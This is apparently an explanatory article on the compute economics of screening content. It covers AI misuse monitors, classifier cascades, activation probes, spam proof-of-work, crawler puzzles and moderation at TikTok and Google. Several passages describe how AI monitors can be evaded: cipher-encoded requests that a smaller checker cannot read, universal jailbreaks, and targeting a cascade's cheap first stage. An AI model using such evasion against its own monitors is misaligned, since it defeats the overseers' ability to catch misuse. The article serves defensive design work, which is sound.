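# Compute asymmetry between content generators and the classifiers that police them

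## How to compare the costs of generating and of checking

Content screening means sorting messages, videos, songs, payments or AI output into what a service allows and what it forbids. Email providers, video platforms, banks and AI companies all screen far more content than people could review. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Software therefore does most of the checking, and every check uses computing power.

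Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the cost of an AI service could double if a second model of similar capability checks every conversation. The checker therefore has to be much cheaper to run, which usually means using a smaller model, and smaller models tend to understand less. An attacker can exploit this gap, which theorists have studied formally, for example by writing a request in a cipher that only the large model can decode. But the checker's job is narrower, because it only has to return one number for one question, such as whether a text would help somebody build a biological weapon, while the large model has to write a whole working answer. Whether the narrower job makes up for the smaller model is an empirical question.

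The *generator* is the person, bot or AI model that produces the content. A *classifier* is a system that labels an item as allowed or not, or gives it a risk score. A *monitor* is a classifier that runs on an AI model's live inputs or outputs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes monitors as a second layer of defence behind the model's own safety training, which it calls brittle. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a *universal jailbreak* works across most requests in a harmful domain.

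### Overhead, screening cost and search cost

"Cost" can mean three things here, and they do not always move together.

*Overhead* is the monitor's compute as a percentage of the compute that the guarded model spends on the same traffic. As a rule of thumb, a language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter (a number adjusted in training) for each token (a word or piece of a word). On this basis, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 140 billion operations per token for a model with 70 billion parameters, 16 billion for one with 8 billion, and 2 billion for one with 1 billion. Monitoring the 70-billion-parameter model would therefore add about 11% to its compute if an 8-billion-parameter monitor read every token once, or about 1.4% if a 1-billion-parameter monitor did. For one real pairing of two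 Anthropic models, the overhead was roughly 25%, according to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues).

The compute a monitor uses depends on how many times it reads the same text, as well as on the size of its model. Some of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested reread the full transcript at each new message. In a conversation of 70 equally long messages, such a monitor reads 2,485 messages, counting repeats, instead of 70. Unless it stores its earlier computation, the small model's overhead grows from 1.4% to about 50%.

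*Screening cost* is the total the defender pays to classify all traffic, nearly all of it harmless. It is the more useful figure when the generator belongs to someone else. An email provider, for example, pays to scan mail but not to write spam, so it can't express its scanning cost as a percentage of its own generating cost.

*Search cost* is the money, compute or working time an attacker needs to find one input, or one method, that gets past the classifier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures it in hours of expert work. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried, but the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A safeguard may therefore stop most people who want to get past it, even if experts always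 can.

The ratio between the two sides' compute bills is, by itself, a poor guide to which side has the advantage, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a classifier costs a hundredth of a cent per item and the service handles a billion items a day. Screening then costs $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. An attacker spends $20,000 once to find a universal jailbreak and reuses it for free. The defender seems to be at a hopeless disadvantage, because it pays to screen all traffic while the attacker pays only for attempts. Now suppose the defender spends $10 million training a better classifier that costs no more to run. Spread over a year's traffic, the training adds less than three thousandths of a cent per item. If the new classifier makes jailbreaks 40 times as expensive to find, the attacker's next one costs $800,000, and a lone attacker can't spread that over billions of items.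 A group that sells or publishes its jailbreaks can spread the cost, so the defender's advantage is not absolute.

### Why rare harm makes false alarms expensive

Most classifiers give each item a score, and the system flags items that score above a *threshold* the operator picks. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Whether a given recall and false positive rate are good depends on the *base rate*, the share of all traffic that is harmful.

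Take a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which sounds respectable, and run it on a million items:

| Base rate | Harmful items | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, while the number of correct detections falls in proportion to the base rate. If the same classifier screened a billion messages a day, it would flag about 10 million harmless ones. If a human reviewer needed a minute for each, reviewing them would take about 167,000 hours a day, or some 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

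Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through this problem for software that scans a network's logs for break-ins. He assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, for a total of 20 suspicious records. Even if the detector catches every one of them, its false positive rate must fall to about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to react to alarms at that point. Recall matters much less in this calculation. With the false positive rate at 1 in 100,000, cutting recall from 100% to 70% only lowers the share of real alarms from two thirds to 58%. Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion holds under fairly large changes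 to them.

Beznosov's (2012) lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection*, repeat a rule from the journal version of Axelsson's article that one should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not with the number of false alarms that could occur. By that rule, the relevant figure for the classifier in the 0.1% row is the more than ten false alarms it raises for every harmful item it catches, rather than its 1% false-alarm rate.

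Operators can account for this when they choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues, who work on monitors at Google DeepMind, give the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks, on the grounds that real attacks are very rare. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, there are 999 harmless prompts for each harmful one, so under this weighting one missed attack still counts as much as about 100 false alarms.

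Benchmark scores need the same correction because, as Pramod and colleagues observe, misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark built to study it. They report recall with the false positive rate held below 10%, which is a sensible way to compare monitors. But at a base rate of 0.1%, a 10% false positive rate would mean about 100 false alarms for every harmful conversation in the traffic.

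The consequences of a false alarm also depend on what the flag triggers. McKenzie and colleagues tested classifiers that look for "high-stakes" conversations, meaning those that might lead to significant harm. At a 1% false positive rate, their best classifier that used very little compute caught 43% of such conversations, and the best large language model they tried caught 55%. They concluded that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. If a flag only triggers a more careful check, however, a false alarm just wastes some compute, and a false positive rate of 20% to 40% becomes tolerable.

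### Cascades

This is the idea behind a *cascade*, a chain of classifiers in which one that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious items to one that uses more. Its modern form comes from face detection. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, needed to check every image at many positions and sizes, which produced an enormous number of small windows, almost none of which contained a face. Their first stage used just two brightness comparisons, or about 60 processor instructions. It kept nearly every face and let through 40% of the non-faces, which later stages could reject. The complete detector had 38 stages and more than 6,000 comparisons. On a test set with 507 faces in 75 million windows, it made only about ten comparisons per window on average, because the early stages rejected most windows. Viola and Jones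 note that an earlier face detector by Rowley and colleagues similarly paired a fast network with a slow one.

The cost of a two-stage cascade is easy to derive. Let the stages cost c1 and c2 per item, and let f be the *escalation rate*, the share of traffic that stage one passes on. Every item incurs c1, and a fraction f of them incurs c2 as well, so the mean cost per item is

C = c1 + f × c2.

The escalation rate f includes both harmful and harmless items. If b is the base rate of harmful items, and stage one escalates a share r of the harmful items and a share p of the harmless ones, then f = b × r + (1 − b) × p.

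Suppose the first stage of a two-stage cascade uses 1 unit of compute per item and the second uses 100. Of a million items, 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Stage one sends 95% of the harmful items (950) and 5% of the harmless ones (49,950) to stage two. That is 50,900 items, or about 5.1% of the total. The mean compute per item is 1 + 0.0509 × 100, or about 6.1 units, compared with 100 if every item went straight to stage two. If the guarded model also uses 100 units per item, the cascade reduces the overhead of checking from 100% to about 6%.

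Harmless items make up 98% of what stage two processes, so they account for nearly all of its compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore leave harmful traffic out of their version of the formula and define f as the share of harmless inputs that stage one passes on. In the example, this lowers the result only from 6.1 units to 6.0.

Stage two also receives a higher proportion of harmful items, about 1.9%, which is nearly 19 times the base rate in the raw traffic. If it catches 90% of those items and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, the cascade produces 855 real alarms and 999 false ones per million items of raw traffic, so nearly half the alarms are real. However, the harmless items that reach stage two are likely to be the confusing ones, as Viola and Jones found with their later stages, so that 2% may be harder to achieve than on ordinary traffic.

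Stage one caps the cascade's recall at 95%, however good stage two is, because it drops 50 of the 1,000 harmful items before stage two can examine them. If stage two has 90% recall, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The operator can raise the cap by lowering stage one's threshold, but then many more harmless items also reach stage two. If stage one passes on 99% of the harmful items and 20% of the harmless ones, the mean compute per item more than triples, to about 21 units.

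Kramár and colleagues use a variant with two thresholds. The first stage, which uses less compute, clears everything below the lower threshold and flags everything above the upper one. Only the uncertain cases in between go to the model that uses more compute. The first stage still limits how much the system can catch, because nothing below the lower threshold is checked again.

A cascade can slightly outperform its second stage used alone on a fixed set of test items. Cunningham and colleagues attributed this to the two classifiers making different mistakes, so that the weaker one screened out more of the second stage's false alarms than its correct detections. They did not necessarily expect the gain to hold against people deliberately looking for weaknesses.

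The faces that Viola and Jones's detector looked for were not trying to evade it, but an attacker can target stage one alone. An item that scores low there never reaches stage two, however good stage two is, so evading the whole cascade takes no more searching than evading stage one. The 95% recall in the example applies to harmful items that did not adapt, and recall on this attacker's items may be close to zero. The operator would be unlikely to notice the attack from compute use. If all 1,000 harmful items slipped past stage one, the escalation rate would drop from 5.09% to just under 5.0%, which an operator would probably take for noise. Sending a random sample of the cleared items to stage two is a partial remedy. A 1% sample adds about 0.95 units to the mean compute per item, and a jailbreak used 100 times then has a 63% chance of reaching stage two at least once. This helps only if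 stage two recognises the jailbreak and the operator acts on the alarm.

### Activation probes

For a language model, the candidate for stage one that needs the least compute is an *activation probe*, a very small classifier that reads numbers the model has already computed. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, which carry information about the text so far. In Llama-3.3-70B, the model McKenzie and colleagues used, the list has 8,192 entries per token, and their probes read it at layer 31 of 80. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each entry by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the products, averages over the tokens and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The model has to compute its activations anyway to answer the user, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. McKenzie and colleagues put this at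 8,192 to 16,384 operations per token, against about 140 billion for the model itself, an overhead of roughly 6 to 12 millionths of a percent. Only whoever runs a model can read its activations. An AI company can attach a probe to its own chatbot, but an email provider cannot attach one to the machine that wrote a spam message, and has to judge the message by its text and where it came from.

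## Email spam and the attempt to charge senders in computation

Sending an email costs almost nothing. In 1992 two computer scientists proposed making the sender's computer do a few seconds of otherwise useless arithmetic for each message. A person writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but sending ten million messages would require many computers. The method, now called *proof of work*, needs no classifier because the recipient's computer checks the arithmetic rather than the content. It never became a general requirement for email, but website owners revived it in 2025 against programs that collect pages for AI companies.

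### Postage paid in processor time

Dwork and Naor (1992) wrote *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* after one of them returned from a short vacation to 241 messages. They looked for a "pricing function", a calculation that is moderately hard to do but easy to check, and for which a thousand answers take about a thousand times as much computation as one. The sender's computer runs the function on a digest of the message, the time and the recipient's address, and attaches the answer. Because the address is part of the input, each recipient requires a new answer. The recipient's mail program checks the answer and discards the message if it is wrong or the time is out of date.

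"Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail" proposes several candidate puzzles for senders to solve, the simplest of which uses square roots modulo a large prime number p. Given x, the sender must find a y whose square leaves the remainder x when divided by p. Checking y takes one multiplication, while the known methods of finding it take at least about log p multiplications, or roughly a thousand for the suggested 1,024-bit prime. Two of the other candidates have a secret shortcut, which a central authority could use to solve the puzzles for wanted bulk mail, such as a conference announcement, for a fee. Users would also keep lists of regular correspondents who don't have to solve a puzzle.

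Adam Back independently devised a similar scheme in 1997 that needs no central authority. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random and changes unpredictably if a single character of the text changes. To make a stamp, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the date, a random starting value and a counter, then hashes the result. It raises the counter and tries again until the hash begins with b zero bits, which makes the stamp valid. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2^b, so a stamp takes 2^b hashes on average, while the recipient needs only one hash to check it. The recipient also keeps a list of used stamps until they expire, so that none can be reused.

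Suppose b is 25 and a computer does a million hashes a second. Making a stamp then takes an average of 2^25 (about 33.6 million) hashes, or about 34 seconds, while checking one takes a millionth of a second. The computer can make about 2,600 stamps a day, so a mailing to ten million people would take it more than ten years. Each additional bit doubles the average work of making a stamp. Because the search is random, about one stamp in 20 takes more than three times the average.

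### The problem of hijacked machines

A stamp must take enough computation to make spamming unprofitable, but little enough that everyone else can still send their mail. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) tried to find such an amount using figures for mid-2004, when people sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day and spammers sent about 47 billion. Mailing lists, which accounted for about 40% of the legitimate mail, needed an exemption because a list can't compute a separate stamp for every subscriber. Excluding list mail, the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day.

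"Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work" first considers a spammer who buys his own computers, spends about a dollar a day running each one, and wants a dollar a day of profit from it. At 0.005 cents a message, roughly the lowest price at which spamming still paid, each machine has to send 40,000 messages a day, and a stamp that takes 2.2 seconds to compute is enough to stop him. But if stamps made spam scarce, the price might return to the 0.1 cents that spammers had once charged. He would then need to send only 2,000 messages a day from each machine, and the stamp would have to take 43 seconds. A limit of 2,000 messages a day is 33 times what the average honest user sends, or about eight times after allowing for the spammer's faster machines.

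Many spammers used viruses to take control of other people's computers instead of buying their own. If a million hijacked machines sent all the spam, each would send about 47,000 messages a day. To cut spam to 1% of legitimate mail, a stamp would have to require 346 seconds of computation per message, limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. That limit is only about four times what an average honest user sends. The owner of a hijacked machine might not notice the extra work, since the machine could solve puzzles in the background without sending any suspicious mail itself.

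Laurie and Clayton then looked at a day of outgoing mail from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The stricter limit would have stopped 1.56% of them from sending all their mail. But 250 messages a day is only about 11 an hour, and people tend to send their mail in bursts, whereas a hijacked machine sends around the clock. On an hourly count, the scheme would have inconvenienced 13% of legitimate users. Puzzles can therefore delay legitimate mail, even though they don't risk misclassifying it as spam. Clayton later wrote in the mailing-list thread *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* that "the bad guys have more computers than the good guys". According to a 2006 commentary on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines made the idea unusable.

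### A price that depends on reputation

The argument assumes that every sender must do the same amount of computation per message. Liu and Camp (2006) dropped that assumption in *Proof of Work can Work*. In the simpler of their two schemes, a sender at an unknown internet address must do 350 seconds of computation per message. After 14 messages that the spam filter doesn't flag, the requirement falls to 10 seconds, and any flagged message returns it to 350 for the next 14. They assumed a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail. In their simulation, spammers spent about 349 seconds per message and honest senders about 52.

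Most of the honest sender's 52 seconds comes from false alarms. With a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in the previous 14 messages is 1 − 0.99^14, or about 13%, and each one temporarily restores the high computation requirement. At a 5% false positive rate, the chance rises to 51% and the average computing time to about 184 seconds. Recall matters much less. Even if the filter caught only 20% of spam, a spammer would get 14 messages in a row past it just 4% of the time and would still need about 335 seconds per message on average. In principle, postage can make a weak filter a strong deterrent, provided the filter rarely flags honest senders' messages.

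This calculation treats the filter's decisions as independent, but spam is repetitive. A spammer who finds one wording that the filter misses can send it repeatedly, and after 14 copies he spends the same 10 seconds as an honest sender. Large legitimate senders also still have a problem, because at 52 seconds per message one computer can send only about 1,660 a day, which is plenty for a person but not for a busy online shop.

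### What spam earned and what stopped it

In 2008 computer scientists measured what a spam message was worth, which Laurie and Clayton had had to guess. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and changed the links in some of its spam to lead to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Over 26 days, the machines they observed tried to send almost 350 million advertisements for an online pharmacy, and 28 recipients tried to buy something, or about one per 12 million messages. At nearly $100 per purchase, that would have brought in $2,732, or roughly $8 per million messages. Hired spammers charged about ten times as much for delivery alone, so the researchers suspected that Storm's operators were selling the drugs themselves. They warned against applying these rates to other campaigns.

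If the rates were at all typical, Laurie and Clayton's price of 0.1 cents a message, or $1,000 per million, was far too high for this kind of spam. On a computer that costs a dollar a day, a stamp taking 0.7 seconds would have cancelled out the pharmacy campaign's revenue, and honest senders would barely have noticed the delay. But Storm's operators did not pay for their computers, and a hijacked machine could still have made more than 120,000 such stamps a day, enough for over twice as many messages as Laurie and Clayton expected it to send.

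Filters were already doing much better. Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the pharmacy messages. At the researchers' test accounts, about 7 in 100,000 reached a Gmail inbox and none reached a Hotmail inbox, while a commercial filter at their university let through 131 in 100,000. One public blacklist of spamming addresses eventually included 81% of the hijacked machines that reported back on their deliveries, most of them before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam.

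A blacklist works well as the first stage of a cascade, because the server can look up an address without reading the message. Email authentication later made a sender's history more useful. The owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) can publish which servers may send its mail and sign each message cryptographically, so the domain can have its own reputation, which a spammer can't easily use. Rewriting each message with a language model may confuse a filter that reads the text, but it doesn't change the sending address or its history.

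In a mailing-list reply to Clayton in 2004, Adam Back wrote that he was using Hashcash to reduce false positives instead of requiring it. A Hashcash stamp would count in a message's favour, and a message without one would go through the usual filtering. This avoids shutting out people who lack the computing power to produce stamps, but it also gives spammers less reason to compute them.

Spam remained costly despite filtering. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that it cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The losses were therefore roughly 100 times that revenue, even without counting losses outside the United States. They add that the damage would have been much greater without private spending on anti-spam technology.

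### Puzzles for AI crawlers

AI companies collect text with crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk and can strain small sites. Anubis, a program by Xe Iaso, gives a visitor's browser a puzzle to solve before letting it into a website. A notice to visitors, reproduced in feedbagel's *Anubis*, compares the scheme to Hashcash and makes the same economic argument, that the extra work is negligible for one person but not for a mass scraper. Re: Factor (2025), a programming blog, worked through a real Anubis puzzle that required 16 zero bits. Puzzles at that setting take 65,536 tries on average, and this one took about 47,000.

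An important difference from email postage is that a browser that solves the puzzle receives a pass it can reuse for a set period, so people do not have to wait at every page. Dwork and Naor ruled out exactly this way of reducing the work per use. Zakaria (2026) objects that a scraper can spread the work of one solution over so many pages that the work per page is negligible, while a human visitor still has to sit through the delay.

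Scrapers that spread their requests over many addresses make fewer requests with each pass. In a discussion of security researcher Tavis Ormandy's critique of Anubis, a website operator called Symbiote reported serving over a million requests to more than 500,000 addresses, which apparently belonged to hacked computers around the world. Another commenter replied that such a scraper would need 500,000 passes, whereas Ormandy's calculations assumed one per site.

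At 16 bits, all 500,000 passes take about 33 billion hashes. How long this takes depends heavily on the software. Hacker News commenter semiquaver gave a rate of about 100,000 hashes a second for an iPhone's browser and more than 200 million for a program written for the same phone's processor. At the higher rate, one phone could earn all the passes in under three minutes. The gap also makes it hard to raise the difficulty. A 24-bit puzzle, which semiquaver met on one site, takes nearly three minutes in the phone's browser but less than a tenth of a second in the faster program. Laurie and Clayton had allowed for spammers being four times as fast as honest users, but the program is 2,000 times as fast as the browser on the same phone. These are one commenter's figures, but even if the faster rate were ten times too high, the passes would take less than half an hour.

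In 2025 Codeberg, a non-profit host for software projects, reported that AI crawlers seemed to have learned to solve the Anubis puzzles, in a post that moelf shared on Hacker News. *Sometimes CPU cores are odd*, published on the Anubis blog the same year, said that adding the proof-of-work challenge "may have been a mistake". A commenter there saw a benefit in Anubis forcing scrapers to run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, as a browser does, which is more trouble than just downloading a page. This requirement makes the puzzle a crude classifier that separates browsers from simple download scripts, but it also rejects people who turn JavaScript off or use text-only browsers. Ormandy wrote in *Anubis* that he sympathised with the tool's aim, having dealt with aggressive crawlers on his own small server, but that it had started to block his access to the Linux kernel's code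 and mailing-list archives.

Anubis has since moved closer to Liu and Camp's design. Release notes in Techaro's *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers* describe checks based on the visitor's network, a challenge that works without JavaScript, and a "weight" for each request, which site owners can use to decide which visitors get a puzzle. Iaso's *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* announces puzzles that need a lot of memory as well as processor time.

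Memory-heavy puzzles, another idea from the fight against spam, narrow the gap between fast and slow computers because memory speed varies less than processor speed. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, 2003) describes a puzzle that took only about four times as long on a 233 MHz television set-top box as on a 3.06 GHz workstation. Such puzzles could also remove much of the advantage of specialised software. However, they don't solve the problem of reusable passes, and a scraper that runs on hijacked computers still puts the burden of the work on their owners.

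## Video and advertising moderation: a small model in front of a large one

Videos take far more computation to check than emails, because a classifier has to process pictures, speech and text together. TikTok receives about 400 million uploads a day, an estimate based on IT-Online's report that it removed about 184 million videos, or roughly 0.5% of all uploads, in the first quarter of 2026. A *multimodal* language model, meaning one that accepts images or video as well as text, can recognise hints and context that older classifiers miss, but running one on every upload would cost too much. Engineers at TikTok and Google have each published methods in which cheaper systems select which content the multimodal model checks.

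### TikTok's router and ranker

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage cascade, a router followed by a ranker, that runs on live traffic at TikTok, ByteDance's video platform.

The router converts each video into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar videos. TikTok keeps a bank of "seed" videos, each a typical example of something it forbids, and the router forwards a new upload to the large model if its embedding is close enough to a seed's.

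The router builds on *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which a largely overlapping team explained the matching in more detail. In their tests, they scored each video by its highest similarity to any seed, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The threshold on this score determines the escalation rate. To send 2.5% of uploads to the ranker, the operator sets the threshold at the score that 97.5% of uploads fall below. Lowering it escalates videos that resemble a seed less closely, and adding seeds also increases the escalation rate unless the operator raises the threshold.

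Some seeds come from software that looks for dense clusters of similar videos, and others are videos whose past matches were mostly real violations. Human moderators add "golden seeds" when they notice a new trend. Adding a seed requires no retraining, so the system can respond to a trend within a day, while updating a conventional classifier takes an average of five days.

Training the embedding model took 20 days on 32 graphics processors. Liang and colleagues used 430 million videos, 230 million of them with detailed labels, to train it to place videos with the same kind of violation close together even if they look different. Wang and colleagues describe their router as needing no labelled data, but if it uses these embeddings, only adding new seeds requires no labelled data.

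The ranker combines an image-reading network with Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained it further on 300,000 examples, split equally among general questions about images, descriptions of videos, and moderation decisions. The moderation examples matched the mix of videos that the router passes on. Training took about 20 hours on eight processors, or 160 processor-hours. The embedding model took more than 15,000 processor-hours, though on older chips. It therefore needed more compute to train than the ranker, even though it needs less to run, not counting the earlier training of the public models that both teams started from.

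To get a score from the ranker, the system asks it whether a video breaks a rule and restricts the answer to "yes" or "no". The model gives each word a raw score, Y for "yes" and N for "no", which the system converts into a probability of violation:

p = e^Y / (e^Y + e^N).

For example, if Y exceeds N by 2, p is about 0.88. TikTok can then set a second threshold, on p, for acting on a video automatically.

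### What the TikTok figures measure

The headline results have several different baselines:

| Result | Compared with |
|---|---|
| F1 score of 61.3 instead of 36.8, a relative gain of 66.5% | An older multimodal classifier, on 50,000 videos that had passed the router |
| 2% of the human-labelled training data | The data used for the older classifier |
| 41% more automatic actions | The live system without the cascade, averaged over 12 kinds of violation |
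| 19% better precision | The live system without the ranker |
| 1.5% of the compute | Running the large model on every upload |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that really are violations. The *F1 score* combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. The ranker's gain did not come from size alone, because the same kind of multimodal model scored 31.3 without further training, below the older classifier.

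The 50,000 test videos all came from the router's output, so the test can't measure how many violations the router missed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router leaves a risk of missed detections. The nearest evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who checked three live trends by hand. Matching against seeds caught 478 of the 486 videos involved, while the existing classifier caught seven. But the system already had seeds for those trends, so the result is weak evidence of how well it catches violations that resemble nothing in the bank.

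In the live test, automatic actions rose for all 12 kinds of violation, by between 22% and 66%. Precision rose as well, so the system was probably catching more real violations, not just raising more false alarms. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the 19% is a relative gain or a rise in percentage points.

The compute figure of 1.5% is harder to reconcile with the rest. The router removed 97.5% of traffic and escalated the other 2.5%, so by the cascade formula, the total should be at least 2.5% of the compute needed to run the large model on everything, plus the compute used by the router. A figure of 1.5% is possible if the escalated videos take less compute than average, for instance because they are shorter, but the paper gives no breakdown.

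If TikTok's 0.5% removal rate is close to the share of videos that break the rules, at most one in five escalated videos would be a violation, even if the router missed none.

### Google's ads: one review for many copies

Google wants to check every ad before it appears, and many ads are copies or slight variations of others. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) used this repetition to save compute in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*. They tested their pipeline on image ads for a single policy, which restricts nudity and other sexual content.

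The pipeline first collects candidates: images whose embeddings are close to those of known violations, images from accounts that have broken the rules before, and in some cases images that score above a threshold on an older classifier.

Next, the pipeline discards inactive ads and images that the large model has already reviewed, removes duplicates, and picks a varied sample to represent the remaining groups. Only this sample goes to the large model, along with a question such as whether the image contains sexually suggestive content. Policy experts test different wordings of the question on a small labelled set, which Google does once per policy rather than once per ad.

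Finally, the system copies each decision to near-identical images, a step called *label propagation*. It stores some of the reviewed images so it can label matching ads that arrive later. It also uses all the newly labelled images to help find candidates in the next round.

The large model processed about 400,000, or 0.1%, of the 400 million images collected over 30 days. Propagation doubled the number of ads that the system labelled as violations. Overall, the pipeline labelled roughly twice as many images as an older multimodal model, with higher precision, and helped prevent more than 15% of impressions of image ads that broke the policy. Qiao and colleagues describe this as twice the recall of the older model, but they don't report recall as a share of all violations, so we don't know how many bad ads were among the images that were never candidates. The 0.1% figure also excludes the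 compute used to produce and compare embeddings.

### Mass production and cheap rewriting

Grouping changes what mass production costs the defender. If n items fall into k groups, the cheap steps cost c1 per item, and the large model costs c2 per group, the total is

C = n × c1 + k × c2.

Say c1 is 1 unit, c2 is 100, and an advertiser uploads 10,000 near-copies of a forbidden ad. Handling them as one group takes 10,100 units, or about 1 unit per ad. Reviewing each one separately would take 1,010,000 units, or 101 per ad. One decision removes all the copies, so uploading more of them gains the advertiser very little.

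An advertiser can defeat this by making every copy different enough to form its own group. The number of groups k then rises to n, and the defender must either pay for 10,000 reviews or leave most of the ads unreviewed. Generative AI makes this much easier, because a program can produce thousands of variations without a designer. The relevant comparison is then between the cost of generating a new version and the cost of reviewing it with the large model.

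How much the advertiser has to change an ad depends on how the system matches images. A basic digital fingerprint changes if a single pixel does, so a trivial edit defeats it. An embedding is more robust, since a new background or a reworded caption may leave it almost unchanged. The advertiser has to change the embedding substantially while still selling the same thing, which is probably harder for a photograph of a particular product than for a vague promise of easy money. Rewriting an ad also doesn't change the account's history, so Google's pipeline can still pick up ads from an account with past violations, although the advertiser may open new accounts.

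The defender could respond by grouping less similar images together, but each mistake would then affect more ads. If the large model misjudges a group's representative, the system can wrongly flag a whole group of harmless ads or let a group of forbidden ones through. An attacker might also design a forbidden ad to resemble one the system has already cleared. These are inferences from how the systems work, since neither Google's paper nor the two from TikTok reports a test against people who rewrite their content to avoid a match.

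Luo, Qiao and colleagues at Google later compared images with written descriptions instead (*Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions*, 2024). Text and images share one set of embeddings, so a description of what a policy forbids can replace an example. This could help with violations that look unlike any earlier ad, as long as someone can describe them.

### Human review as the most expensive stage

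Human review is usually the last stage of the cascade. According to TikTok, automated systems check each upload first. If they find a possible violation, they either remove the video or pass it to a human team, depending on their confidence in the classification.

Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, studied how language models could reduce this work at Google. They estimated that a human label costs around 100 times as much as a model's, based on a commercial labelling price of 8 cents per item. At the model prices they quote, 0.08 cents pays for about 1,600 characters of text, so adding long policy instructions would narrow the gap.

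In a test on a live review queue covering more than 20 policies, a language model used as a pre-filter kept 95.1% of the violations and decided 41.5% of the queue automatically, leaving 58.5% for people. At the prices above, the average cost per item falls from 8 cents to about 4.8 cents. TikTok's router saves much more, partly because content in a review queue is already suspicious, so fewer items are obviously harmless. The other 4.9% of violations would go through without human review.

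A model can also check people's work. In one design that Thomas and colleagues propose, a person and a model judge the same item, and extra reviewers step in if the two disagree. In another, the model highlights passages that may break a rule. When Google tried this, raters' precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. Thomas and colleagues warn that such help could bias raters towards agreeing with the model.

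*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) directly compared people and models on 1,500 videos. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing next to unsuitable content. The task was to identify videos about drugs, alcohol and tobacco, videos about death, injury and war, and videos for children, using at most the first 60 seconds of each.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Cost for 1,500 videos |
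|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | $974 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | $56 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | $419 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | $25 |

Human review cost about 65 cents per video, and Flash-Lite cost less than 2 cents. The larger version of each model did little or no better than the smaller one. Running Flash-Lite on 400 million videos a day would still cost about $7.4 million, compared with $185,000 for running it only on the 2.5% that a router like TikTok's would pass on.

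The models found about as many of the relevant videos as people did, or somewhat fewer, but raised more false alarms. Based on the precision and recall figures, Flash-Lite wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless videos, compared with about 2% for people. False alarms matter more on real traffic than in this test, where 55% of the videos were positive. If 0.5% were positive, Flash-Lite would flag about 177,000 of every million videos, nearly all of them harmless. Running the model would cost about $18,500, and having people check the flagged videos would cost another $115,000. The cost of checking would be lower if ordinary harmless videos are easier to clear than the ones in the test, as they probably are.

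Some of the errors were simple misunderstandings. All six models in the study classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer". The models generally did worse on content in other languages than on content in English. The comparison with people somewhat favours people, because human reviewers also supplied the labels, with a senior colleague checking a sample. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

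### Platforms replace reviewers

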